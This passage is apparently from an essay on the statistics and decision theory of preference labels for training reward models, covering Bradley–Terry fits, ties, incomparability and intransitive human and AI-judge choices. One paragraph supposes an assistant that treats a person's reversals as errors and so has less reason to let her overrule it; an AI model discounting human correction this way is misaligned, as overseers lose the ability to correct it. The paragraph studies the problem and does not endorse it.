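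Another justification assumes that the labeller's impression of each response is its utility plus a random error, and that she chooses the response that makes the better impression. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, F is exactly logistic. If they follow a normal distribution, the result is the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which psychologists have used since the 1920s. A 99.9% preference corresponds to a utility gap 6.3 times as large as a 75% preference under the logistic curve, and 4.6 times as large under the normal one. The choice of curve therefore matters most for very lopsided pairs, where contrary labels are rarest and the data provide the least evidence about which curve is right.

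Fang and colleagues add that, among models with the same average scores, Bradley–Terry leaves the outcomes as uncertain as possible, and they compare its role to that of the normal distribution in statistics. This property makes Bradley–Terry a sensible default, but it isn't evidence about how labellers make mistakes.

### The cycle-sum rule

The logistic form does have a consequence that developers can check. Write ℓ(A, B) for the log odds that A beats B. If rewards exist, each of these is a difference between two rewards, and around a cycle the rewards cancel:

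ℓ(A, B) + ℓ(B, C) + ℓ(C, A) = (r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0.

The same holds for longer cycles. Conversely, if the log odds sum to zero around every cycle and a chain of comparisons connects all the responses, there are scalar rewards that reproduce every frequency. We can construct these rewards by giving one response, say C, a reward of 0 and every other response the sum of the log odds along a chain of comparisons from it to C. Because every cycle sums to zero, all chains from a response to C give the same total, so the rewards are consistent. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) calls the multiplied form of this zero-sum condition Luce's Product Rule.

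Suppose A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time. Each frequency corresponds to odds of 3 to 1, so under the Bradley–Terry model the odds of A beating C must be 9 to 1, or 90%. If labellers choose A over C only 80% of the time, their choices still satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, but no Bradley–Terry rewards fit them. With equal numbers of labels for each pair, the best-fitting rewards predict about 70% for the first two pairs, which is too low, and about 85% for A over C, which is too high.

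A labeller with these frequencies could still have a utility function in the wider sense. Davidson and Marschak show that strong stochastic transitivity is enough when there are three options. For example, the curve F could reach 75% at a utility gap of 1 and rise only to 80% at a gap of 2. B's utility is midway between A's and C's under both this curve and the logistic one, because A beats B as often as B beats C. The 80% is therefore evidence against the logistic form, but it leaves open whether frequencies reveal utility.

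The rule is demanding because Bradley–Terry has to reproduce all 36 pairwise frequencies among nine responses with eight free numbers. Testing it requires repeated labels for the same pairs. Even with 100 labels for each of the three pairs in the example, the shortfall from 90% to 80% is only about twice its standard error. There are enough votes between chatbots to test the rule, and *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) found a small but statistically significant departure from it in those votes.

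One reason to expect departures from the cycle-sum rule is that similar things are easier to compare. In *Choice-based cardinal utility*, Baccelli and Mongin (2016) recount an example that Leonard Savage put to Luce. A boy slightly prefers a pony to an ordinary bicycle, and slightly prefers a better bicycle to the pony, but he chooses the better bicycle over the ordinary one without hesitation. If each slight preference means choosing that option 52% of the time, the cycle-sum rule implies that he should choose the better bicycle over the ordinary one only 54% of the time. Similarly, raters may almost always prefer a poem with its misprints corrected to the uncorrected version, yet choose either version only about half the time over a quite different poem.

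A more flexible F could rise steeply enough to fit the boy's three bicycle frequencies by themselves, but it might not fit them together with his other choices. Suppose he also has three unrelated toys, and chooses the first over the second 52% of the time, the second over the third 52%, and the first over the third 54%. The quadruple condition implies that two steps of 52% must always produce the same frequency between the first and last options, so no curve can fit both the toys and the bicycles.

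### Always noticed, but how important?

Even if choice frequencies satisfied every condition, it would still be unclear what the scale measures. Psychologists had a saying that equally often noticed differences are equal "unless noticed always or never". Davidson and Marschak give the example that people always choose 6 cents over 5 cents and $5,000 over nothing. If utility is defined from frequencies, these two differences in utility must be equal, which Davidson and Marschak call "intuitively absurd". They avoid the problem by assuming that no choice is certain, and in their experiment they paired wagers of similar value.

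Text labellers will often meet such pairs. In the medicine example, suppose three answers are identical except that one has a spelling mistake and another gives a dangerous dose. A careful labeller always prefers the correct answer to either of the others, so the labels from those two comparisons don't show that the spelling mistake is trivial and the wrong dose could kill a child.

The less serious error can even produce the larger reward gap. If nearly everyone notices the spelling slip, the correct answer might beat the misspelt one 99% of the time, which gives a reward gap of 4.6. If few labellers know the right dose, the correct answer might beat the dangerous one only 70% of the time, which gives a gap of 0.85. With a KL penalty weight of 1, training would then multiply the odds of the correct answer against the misspelt one by 99, but its odds against the dangerous one by only 2.3.

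A defender of frequencies can answer that large gaps should be measured by adding up small ones. Between the correct dose and a lethal one there might be a series of answers, each slightly further off than the last and losing to it 75% of the time. Twenty such steps add up to a gap of 22, which no direct comparison could reveal. Debreu's conditions would handle large gaps this way, which is why they require so many options. However, the total then depends on how many steps labellers can tell apart. A labeller might also distinguish twenty such steps in page layout, and the gap between the best and worst layouts would then equal the gap between a correct dose and a lethal one.

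Baccelli and Mongin's general objection is that choice frequencies don't reveal differences in preference, though they accept that frequencies are genuine data about choice. They argue that a utility scale means only what the axioms behind it mean, and that these axioms don't refer to preference differences. They add that economists developed theories of random choice for people who either have no settled preference ordering or make errors in acting on one, and that it would be strange to credit such people with an ordering of preference differences.

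The last point seems too strong. Someone can have firm views about how much better one answer is than another and still occasionally press the wrong button, and she plausibly does so less often when the difference is large. But this is a hypothesis about errors, and it needs its own evidence, which Debreu's theorem doesn't supply.

Sen and Weymark object to expected utility on the grounds that other representations fit the same preferences, and a similar objection applies here. Baccelli and Mongin point out that if utility differences represent a comparison of gaps, ratios of the exponentials of those utilities represent it equally well. The Bradley–Terry model can be written either way, using differences between rewards or ratios of strengths, which are the exponentials of the rewards. In the example where A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 75% and A beats C 90%, the rewards are 2.2, 1.1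 and 0, so the steps are equal. The strengths are 9, 3 and 1, so the step from B to A is three times the step from C to B. Both predict the same choices. Policy training averages the rewards, but the frequencies give no reason to average rewards rather than strengths.

### Xing's attention-limited model

In the medicine example, the labels go wrong because labellers notice one fault more easily than the other. Xing's paper, published in July 2026, builds a model around this problem. Let Δ be the difference in value that a labeller would find between two responses if she took account of everything relevant. The model makes the log odds of her choice

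ℓ = d + a · Δ.

The multiplier a, which is zero or positive, measures how strongly the difference affects her choice. The term d is a default tendency, such as a habit of choosing the first response or the more confident one. Both can vary from pair to pair. If d is zero and a is the same for every pair, the Bradley–Terry model is correct and the reward is a times the true value.

Xing motivates the equation with rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of a better decision against the effort of acquiring information, but doesn't derive it from the theory in full generality. When information about a pair is hard to acquire, a is small. In the theory, a person's accuracy also depends on what she stands to gain from the right choice. This would help the frequency reply if labellers gave more attention to more important differences. But a labeller doesn't bear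 the consequences of a wrong answer, so unless her pay or conscience makes up for it, the stakes for her may be much the same whether she is checking a dose of medicine or a joke.

A split near 50–50 can therefore mean either that the responses are almost equally good or that one is much better in a way that is hard to see. Bradley–Terry treats both cases as a small gap. A pair that is hard to judge also requires more labels. Suppose a developer wants to know which of two responses is better, with at most a 5% chance of error, and knows how large the difference is. If a · Δ is 0.1, so that labellers choose the better response 52.5% of the time, Xing's bound requires at least 324 labels. Halving the attention quadruples the bound.

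Uneven attention can also corrupt the ranking. In Xing's example, responses A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. Labellers easily see the difference between B and C but attend much less to the other two pairs. In one version, A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% and B beats C 88%. The majority prefers the better response in every pair, yet the Bradley–Terry rewards that best fit equal numbers of labels are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, which put B first. This happens because B beats C much more often than A does. More labels in the same proportions wouldn't help, because these rewards are already the best fit to the exact frequencies.

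A developer with enough repeated labels could detect that error, because the three frequencies break the cycle-sum rule. They also violate strong stochastic transitivity, since A beats B but beats C less often than B does. Xing's non-identification result is more troubling because it also covers data with no such violations. Suppose A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 75% and A beats C 90%. Bradley–Terry fits these frequencies exactly, with B's value halfway between A's and C's. But the same frequencies would also arise if the true values of A, B and C were 10, 1 and 0 and the attention multipliers were 0.12 for A and B, 1.10 for B and C, and 0.22 for A and C.

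If there are no default tendencies, any values that rank the responses as the majorities do can explain the data. If default tendencies can vary freely, any values at all can explain them, even in the reverse order. Neither a larger reward model nor more labels of the same kind would change this. The result shows that inferring the gaps between values from choice frequencies requires an assumption about attention that the labels can't confirm. It allows every pair its own multiplier, which is very permissive, and it doesn't show that real attention varies that much.

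### What a label contains when the size of the gap is known

Testing how much a choice reveals about the size of a gap requires data in which the size is known independently. Xing uses data from a perception experiment in which twenty-five people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, trying to pick the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew which bar was closer and by how much, on a scale from 0 to 3.

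A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, where 1 bit would identify it with certainty. It carried only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. Response times carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

The figure of 0.0001 is little evidence against the frequency reply, because it follows almost entirely from the design. Either bar was equally likely to be the closer one, so a single choice of the left bar could hardly indicate whether the difference was large or small. The reply concerns repeated choices, and in this task their frequencies did track the size of the difference. Over all participants, the choices followed a logistic curve, with the log odds of picking the closer bar rising by 1.14 for each unit of difference.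 On that curve, people pick the closer bar about 76% of the time at a difference of 1, 91% at 2 and 97% at 3.

However, they track it very differently from person to person. The slope of the curve ranged from 0.45 for the least sensitive participant to 2.70 for the most sensitive. The most sensitive participant would spot a difference of 1 about 94% of the time, while the least sensitive would spot a difference of 3 only 79% of the time. Someone who pooled their answers without recording who gave them could easily conclude that the smaller difference was the larger one. Preference datasets pool labellers' answers in this way, and different labellers often judge different pairs.

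One extra second spent looking at a bar was associated with a rise of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, almost as much as a full unit of real difference. Xing compares this to the default term d, but notes that people may also look longer at a bar because they are already about to choose it. Unlike people labelling text, the participants were judging angles, so the task had no small differences that mattered a great deal.

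### The missing premise

Frequencies that meet Debreu's conditions therefore yield a scale of discriminability, which measures how reliably people tell two responses apart. A developer who treats it as a utility scale must also assume that the chance of choosing the better response depends only on how much better it is, in the same way for every pair. This may be roughly true of short replies that differ only in clarity or friendliness, if the same labellers judge them all. It is much less plausible when some faults are obvious and others take expertise to find.

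Choices between lotteries can test the premise. Suppose a single utility function accounts for both a person's choice frequencies and her choices between even-chance wagers. Davidson and Marschak prove that she then chooses A over B at least as often as C over D exactly when she chooses a coin toss between A and D over one between B and C at least half the time. Their experiment didn't test this link directly. Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities fitted to larger language models' choices come close to the values those models place on lotteries. This is evidence of a similar kind, though only for models and for descriptions of events.

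In the medicine example, the test fails. The correct answer beat the misspelt one 99% of the time and the dangerous one 70% of the time. If those frequencies measured utility, a parent should prefer a coin toss between the correct and dangerous answers to one between the correct and misspelt answers, but no parent who knew what was wrong with the dose would prefer that.

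## Completeness: forced choices, ties and incomparable responses

Ordinal and cardinal scales both require completeness, meaning that a labeller must find at least one of any two responses at least as good as the other. The usual data come from an interface with two buttons and no way to skip, which records a choice even when she can't compare the responses, so they can't reveal a failure of completeness.

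Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether his short story is ready to send to magazines. One response is blunt and accurate, and tells him that the plot stalls halfway through. The other is kind and vague, and suggests a little more polish. A labeller presses the button for the blunt response. Her press could reflect any of these:

- Strict preference: she finds the blunt response at least as good as the kind one, but not the reverse.
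- Indifference: she finds each at least as good as the other, and presses either button.
- Incomparability: she finds neither at least as good as the other, and presses a button because she has to.
- A preference made up on the spot: she had no view until the question arrived, then formed one from whatever caught her attention. Tomorrow she might form the opposite one.

A forced choice produces the same record whether the rater is indifferent between the two responses, finds them incomparable or makes up a preference on the spot. Of these, only incomparability violates completeness. Preferences made up on the spot can be complete, but they may not last.

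### The small-improvement test

When a labeller prefers neither of two responses, she may be indifferent between them or find them incomparable. A small improvement to one response can distinguish these cases. Call the blunt response A, the kind one B, and the blunt one with a typo fixed A⁺. If she prefers A⁺ to A and is indifferent between A and B, transitivity requires her to prefer A⁺ to B. So if she prefers A⁺ to A but still can't choose between A⁺ and B, she was not indifferent between A and B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces this argument to the 1950s, when Luce published a version that he credited to Howard Raiffa.

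Experiments outside language modelling have tried to distinguish incomplete preferences from indifference. In *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, people chose between a sure gain and a coin toss between two gains, or postponed the choice to a second session. The experimenters added a small gain for choosing at once, to check that people who postponed were not merely indifferent. In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021), people could select several options from a menu. Models of incomplete preferences best described 22% of the participants.

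A labeller who fails the test with text might still have an ordinary utility function but not notice small differences. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, model someone who states a preference only when the utilities of two options differ by more than a threshold. They distinguish this from incomparability, which they represent with several utility functions that rank the options differently.

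One small improvement can't distinguish these explanations. With a threshold of 1 and utilities of 0 for A, 0.6 for B and 1.2 for A⁺, the labeller prefers A⁺ to A but can't choose between B and either of them. Two improvements can distinguish them. Suppose A⁺⁺ also fixes a clumsy sentence, and she prefers it to A⁺. A⁺⁺ and A then differ in utility by more than twice the threshold, so B can't be within one threshold of both. If she can't choose between B and any of the three blunt versions, no utility function with a fixed threshold fits her choices.

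Even then, philosophers disagree about what the test shows. *The small improvement argument* (2008) claims that the test can't distinguish incomparability from vagueness in the word "better". The blunt response might be a borderline case of "better than the kind one", just as some men are borderline cases of "bald". Ruth Chang holds that such options are comparable but stand in a fourth relation, which she calls "on a par". Others think one option is better or the two are equal, but we don't know which.

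The last view matters most to a developer, because better labelling won't produce a definite ranking if the labeller doesn't have one. If she merely doesn't know the right ranking, more time or information could help her find it, and a single reward remains a sensible target.

### What a tie means in a dataset

Many labelling tools offer a tie option, but their instructions define ties in different ways. *Aya Model* (2024) reproduces instructions that tell annotators to use ties sparingly, "only if you really can't decide", so a tie can mean either equality or indecision. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) reserves "Tie" for equally good responses and uses another label both for pairs where both responses are bad and for pairs that annotators can't judge, which separates indecision from equality but not from low quality.

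Analysts often drop ties. Xing dropped the 31% of votes that were ties from a set of 57,477 collected by Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) kept only 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons. The loss seems harmless there because the paper, unlike Chatbot Arena's visitors, followed a fixed rule, under which two responses tied only if they matched on every criterion applied, up to a maximum of four.

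The alternative to dropping ties is to count each one as half a win for each side, as *Command A* (2025) does when it compares models. The choice changes the apparent gap between models. If A wins 60 comparisons, loses 10 and ties 30, dropping the ties gives it an 86% win rate and a Bradley–Terry lead of 1.8. Counting them as half wins gives 75% and a lead of 1.1. In Xing's analysis of the Arena votes, counting ties as half wins also weakened the evidence that no scalar score fits the votes, raising the p-value from 0.008 to 0.06.

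Most Arena ties probably don't mean that the two responses are incomparable. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, had a language model rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 Arena queries. Ties were 37% more likely than usual for the easiest queries and 35% more likely for the most objective ones, where both models can be right. Ties were less common for the most subjective queries, where one might expect people to struggle to weigh different merits. But visitors can vote on impulse, so a decisive vote doesn't prove that the voter has a settled ranking.

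Language models may be worse than people at reporting that a pair has no ranking. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave two models a person's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles that person would prefer. The models were always right when the ranking determined the answer, but when it didn't, they almost never gave the correct reply, "can't decide". A developer who uses such a model as a labeller can't assume that a definite answer reflects a preference.

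### How a reward model scores an undecided pair

Suppose there is no tie button, and a labeller who can't choose between A and B picks each half the time. The Bradley–Terry model then gives the two responses equal rewards. This does no harm for that pair alone, because training leaves the reference policy's odds between them unchanged.

If she picks A⁺, the version with the typo fixed, over A 90% of the time, the reward of A⁺ must be 2.2 higher than that of A. Because B has the same reward as A, the model predicts that she also picks A⁺ over B 90% of the time, so fixing one typo would nearly settle her choice between candour and kindness.

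Collecting labels for A⁺ against B doesn't solve the problem. If the labeller splits evenly on that pair too, the three frequencies break the cycle-sum rule. With equal numbers of labels for each pair, the best-fitting rewards are −0.58 for A, 0 for B and 0.58 for A⁺. These rewards rank the kind response (B) above the blunt one with the typo (A) and below the blunt one without it (A⁺), although the labeller ranked B neither above A nor below A⁺. With a penalty weight β of 0.25, training divides the odds of A against B by ten and multiplies the odds of A⁺ against B by ten.

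As with Savage's boy and the pony, these frequencies could also come from someone who has a complete ranking but finds unlike things hard to compare. A developer who wants to distinguish this case from an incomplete ranking has to let labellers report that they have no preference.

That report also needs a suitable model. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, propose a version of Bradley–Terry from 1967 in which

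P(labeller prefers y₁ to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + θ · exp(r(x, y₂))),

where θ is at least 1 and ties take up the remaining probability. With θ = 2 and equal rewards, each response wins a third of the time and a third of the comparisons are ties. Liu and colleagues prove that if forced labellers break ties at random, ordinary Bradley–Terry understates the gaps. The effect is modest at this value of θ, where a true gap of 1 comes out as 0.90.

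In their model, a tie still indicates that two rewards are close. If A and B have equal rewards, A⁺ must beat B exactly as often as it beats A, so the model can't represent a labeller who prefers A⁺ to A but repeatedly judges A⁺ and B to be tied.

Liu and colleagues also print pairs from a public dataset to which ten reward models gave almost equal average scores. In one pair, both responses answer a request for a running routine by asking what kind the user wants, and people could plausibly find them equally good. In another, one response lists several interpretations of *Oliver Twist*, while the other discusses homelessness and poverty at length. The scores can't show whether labellers found the second pair equally good, couldn't rank them or disagreed with one another. Disagreement is common. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 10,000 pairs with four annotators each and found opposing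 preferences in about 39%, after setting aside pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference.

### Preferences made up on the spot

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many labels may not reflect genuine preferences. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when Philip Converse found that many people asked the same political question months apart gave essentially random answers. They distinguish non-attitudes, where a person has no view and answers only to complete the task, from constructed preferences, which a person assembles from whatever considerations come to mind.

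Ghafouri and colleagues draw their own evidence from two datasets of numerical scores. In PRISM, they found 44 cases where the same person had scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One of the 14 was a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which the same person scored 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were, and 16.7% of the ratings for pairs of equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points.

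These findings are weaker evidence about comparisons, because someone who can't say whether a greeting deserves 10 or 100 may still know which of two greetings is better. The 44 cases also include only inconsistent answers, so the shares within them don't show how common non-attitudes are.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, and very different explanations could produce this figure. Leaving ties aside, people could have a weak preference on every pair and follow it 80% of the time, which would make their two answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Or they could have firm preferences on about 36% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest. The first explanation implies a reward gap of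 1.4 for every pair, while the second implies large gaps for about a third of the pairs and none for the others. Two labels per pair can't distinguish these explanations, but many repeated labels could.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if someone would choose A in 75% of contexts, it can be reasonable to train on that as a weak preference. They object that the usual noise models don't distinguish this case from one where the person has no preference, or where her answer depends on the wording or the order of presentation.

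### The argument from plural values

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people ordinarily construct their preferences from reasons and values. In their model, a person evaluates options by several standards, tries to weigh the results against one another, and then decides. The weighing can fail, as in their example of a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They argue that options can be good or bad in such distinct ways that it makes no sense to rank them, a possibility that a scalar reward can't express.

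Having several values is not enough to produce such a gap. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, stresses that incomparability is a relation between options, not between objectives. Someone who cares about both apples and oranges may be exactly indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges. Our labeller will have no difficulty if the kind response gets the plot completely wrong, or if the blunt one is only slightly more accurate and insults the writer. The argument therefore supports gaps where neither response's advantage is overwhelming, and how many pairs of responses meet that condition is an empirical question.

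Developers can often make incomparable responses comparable by telling annotators how to rank the criteria. The annotators in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* had to put correctness first and consider politeness only to break ties. Under that rule, every annotator can choose the blunt but more correct response, but the label then reflects the developer's priorities instead of the annotator's own weighing. A developer may want this for a medical assistant, though it makes the labels harder to defend as a measurement of what people prefer.

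### Acting without a ranking

The chatbot has to tell the writer something, so it will end up choosing between candour and kindness even if nobody can rank them, but its choice need not express a ranking. Sen distinguishes optimising, choosing an option at least as good as every other, from maximising, choosing an option with no better alternative. If preferences over a finite set are complete and transitive, the two rules select the same options. If the labeller prefers the corrected blunt response (A⁺) to the one with the typo (A) and can't compare the kind response (B) with either, no option is optimal, but A⁺ and B are both maximal. A policy that mostly gives A⁺ or one that mostly gives B is therefore acceptable, but a policy that leaves the typo in is not.

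The developer still has to pick a policy, and can do so deliberately, for example by deciding that a writing tutor should be blunt. Forced labels make such a decision look like a fact about the labeller. They can also make her look unreliable, since she may reverse her choice when shown the same pair again. Benavoli and colleagues study an assistant that learns a person's preferences and decides when to defer to her. If the assistant treats her reversals as errors and is overconfident in its estimate of what she wants, it has less reason to let her overrule it.

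Choosing without a ranking can lead to a worse result over a series of choices. Someone who swaps A⁺ for B, and later B for A, makes two permissible choices but ends up with the version that has the typo. Money-pump arguments use sequences like this to try to show that certain preferences let others exploit a person. A chatbot that answers once avoids the problem, but one that repeatedly revises a draft would need to keep a record of what it had already rejected.

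## Transitivity: cycles within and between labellers

An ordinal reward also needs transitivity, because no three numbers can put A above B, B above C and C above A. Comparisons can reveal a failure of transitivity, although forcing a choice hides any failure of completeness. But three labels that form a cycle are weak evidence of intransitive preferences, since a labeller with a settled ranking can produce them by mistake. Tests of transitivity therefore use choice frequencies.

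### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

As before, P(A, B) is the probability that a labeller chooses A over B. The labeller can be one person who answers repeatedly or a random member of a group. Suppose P(A, B) and P(B, C) are both at least 50%.

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires P(A, C) to be at least 50% too.
- Strong stochastic transitivity, which Davidson and Marschak tested with wagers, requires P(A, C) to be at least as high as the larger of the other two.

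The Bradley–Terry model is stricter still, since the cycle-sum rule fixes P(A, C) exactly. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the conditions allow the following results for A against C:

| A beats C | Weak | Strong | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | holds | holds | holds |
| 80% | holds | holds | fails |
| 60% | holds | fails | fails |
| 40% | fails | fails | fails |

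Only the last row is a cycle. A reward can rank every pair the way labellers more often choose, with equal rewards for even splits, exactly when weak stochastic transitivity holds. Let A ≿ B mean that P(A, B) is at least 50%. This relation is complete because P(A, B) and P(B, A) add up to 1, and weak stochastic transitivity makes it transitive, so a reward can represent it.

The labeller in the 60% row need not be confused. Someone might choose a blunt review without a typo over the same review with one 90% of the time, but choose either version over a kind review only 55% of the time, because similar texts are easier to compare. This pattern violates the strong condition but still gives a clear ranking.

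### Three sources of cycles

One person can produce a stable cycle by weighing different qualities in different pairs. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky offered students a series of gambles, each with a slightly smaller prize and a slightly higher chance of winning than the one before. Some students chose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, because the chances looked almost the same. They the chose the better chance when comparing the first and last gambles, because the difference in chances was obvious. Tversky had selected the students for this tendency, so the experiment is evidence that such cycles exist but not that they are common.

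The same could happen with text. Suppose three explanations of how vaccines work are 100, 200 and 300 words long, and each longer one is slightly more accurate. A labeller who overlooks small differences in accuracy prefers the 100-word explanation to the 200-word one, and the 200-word one to the 300-word one. When she compares the shortest with the longest, she notices the difference in accuracy and picks the longest.

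*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes artificial cycles of this kind, built from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with four responses to each prompt and separate annotations for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. The researchers took three responses and compared each pair on a different quality, so that each response beat one of the others. Such cycles are evidently possible with ordinary responses, but the researchers chose which quality decided each pair, so the dataset isn't evidence that labellers switch between qualities in this way.

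Cycles can also arise when no individual labeller has cyclic preferences. Suppose a third of labellers rank three responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. The first and third groups prefer A to B, the first and second prefer B to C, and the second and third prefer C to A, so each of these win rates is 2/3. The pooled win rates violate weak stochastic transitivity even though every labeller has a complete and transitive ranking. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century.

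The third source of cycles is sampling noise, which produces them even when Bradley–Terry is exactly right. If three responses are equally good and a labeller picks at random, one label per pair gives a cycle 25% of the time. With true win rates of 75%, 75% and 90%, this falls to about 11%.

More data could separate these sources of cycles. Noise averages out when the same people label the same pairs repeatedly, and cycles caused by pooling disappear when the developer analyses each labeller separately. A cycle that remains after both steps is in one person's own preferences. But few preference datasets have enough repeated labels from each person to test for this.

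### Datasets that cannot contain a cycle

Many datasets can't show a cycle. A cycle needs at least three responses to one prompt and a label for each pair among them. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that some public datasets compare only two responses per prompt. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) explain in *LFQA-HP-1M* that even three responses aren't always enough. If B has beaten both A and C, no result between A and C can complete a cycle.

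Other formats rule cycles out by design. The labellers for InstructGPT ranked whole sets of responses, and comparisons taken from one person's ranking or scores are always transitive. Jahan and colleagues' dataset contains 1.3 million comparisons of long answers, and one of its three sources is a collection of posts from Reddit and Stack Exchange. In that collection, one comment counts as preferred to another if it appeared later and still received a higher score. Since "later" and "higher" are both transitive, these preferences cannot form a cycle, whatever the readers thought. Data in these formats would look transitive even if people's preferences were not, just as an interface with only two buttons makes preferences look complete even if they are not.

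### The Chatbot Arena votes

Chatbot Arena has a similar limitation, because visitors usually write their own prompts and see two answers. Xing therefore treats the models as the options and tests whether one score per model can account for the votes. Xing dropped ties and kept pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes, which left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

The test splits the log odds of the votes into a score part and a cyclic part. The score part is the set of score differences that best fits the observed log odds by least squares, with more weight on pairs with more votes. The cyclic part is the remainder. With the same weights, the sums of squares of the two parts add up to the sum of squares of the log odds, so each part has a definite share of the total.

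If each pair of options gets the same number of votes, and A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 75% and A beats C 80%, then the log odds around the cycle from A to B to C and back to A are 1.10, 1.10 and −1.39. These add up to 0.81 rather than 0. The cyclic part on each pair is a third of this sum, 0.27. The score parts are 0.83, 0.83 and −1.66, which add up to 0. The cyclic share is about 5%. In Condorcet's case, all three log odds are 0.69, so the score part is zero and the cyclic share is 100%.

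In the Arena votes, the cyclic share was 4.2%. Some of that is noise, since a finite sample never fits a set of scores exactly. To find out how much, Xing fitted Bradley–Terry scores, simulated new votes from them 2,000 times and measured the cyclic share of each simulation. The average was 2.5%, and 0.8% of simulations reached the observed share (p = 0.008).

The departure from Bradley–Terry is probably real but small. The best scores lose about 0.0034 bits per comparison relative to a perfect description of the observed frequencies, or about 0.0013 bits after a rough correction for noise. Condorcet's case loses 0.082 bits, at least 24 times as much. The evidence for a departure weakens if ties count as half wins, and disappears if the analysis also includes pairs with fewer votes.

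Xing overstates the result by calling it a rejection of every scalar score. The test assumes the logistic curve, and the example with a cyclic share of 5% has no majority cycle. A clear ranking of the models, or even a utility scale with another curve, might fit the votes. Xing examined many trios of models, and none showed a cyclic pattern strong enough to stand out among them.

The test also pools votes across visitors and prompts. If one model is best at code, another at poetry and a third at arithmetic, the models could form a cycle even if every visitor ranked the answers to each prompt consistently. So the test is direct evidence about scores for chatbots, but only indirect evidence about rewards for individual responses.

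### Language models as judges

Researchers can ask a language model to compare every pair of responses, so most of the direct evidence on text comes from AI judges. Jahan and colleagues had three models judge pairs of long answers, asked each question three times and took the majority verdict. GPT-4o violated transitivity in 4.7% of cases, Llama-4-Scout in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5-flash in 15.3%. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found rates on UltraFeedback of 10.8% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 7.6% for its 70-billion-parameter version.

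Gupta and Kumar's *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) reports lower figures. Four judges compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents for coherence, and between 0.8% and 4.1% of all triples were cycles. Percentages from different papers may not be comparable, because their denominators can differ. Gupta and Kumar divide by all triples, and a judge who chose at random would produce cycles in 25% of them. The random rate is 50% if a researcher leaves out triples in which the first two verdicts already rule out a cycle.

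Gupta and Kumar stress that, despite these low averages, 33% to 50% of documents contain at least one cycle. For the most consistent judge, this is roughly what chance would produce. Eight summaries form 56 triples, so a rate of 0.8% spread evenly would give about 36% of documents at least one cycle, and the observed figure was 33%. For the least consistent judge, a rate of 4.1% spread evenly would have affected about 90% of documents. Its cycles occurred in only half, and one document had 17 of them, so something about particular documents made their summaries hard to order.

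These cycles are likely due in part to responses being close in quality. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) found in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* that GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts generally became less transitive as the compared models became more similar in performance. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was less transitive throughout. All these judges are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so cycles may now be less frequent. Cycles among nearly equal responses also do little harm, because a reward that misranks them favours a response that is only slightly worse.

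Noise and close quality don't explain everything. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, repeatedly asked seven open models to compare all pairs of 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke was funnier, whom a runaway car should hit, which city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life. The violations of strong stochastic transitivity were nearly always larger than a single ranking with independent errors could produce. They remained significant even among answers to the same wording in the same order. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

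Chawla and colleagues propose that each model behaves like a pool of judges with different rankings, and that each answer follows one judge's ranking. A statistical model with several rankings often predicted choices better than one with a single ranking. This would be Condorcet's paradox within one labeller, and averaging the answers would hide it.

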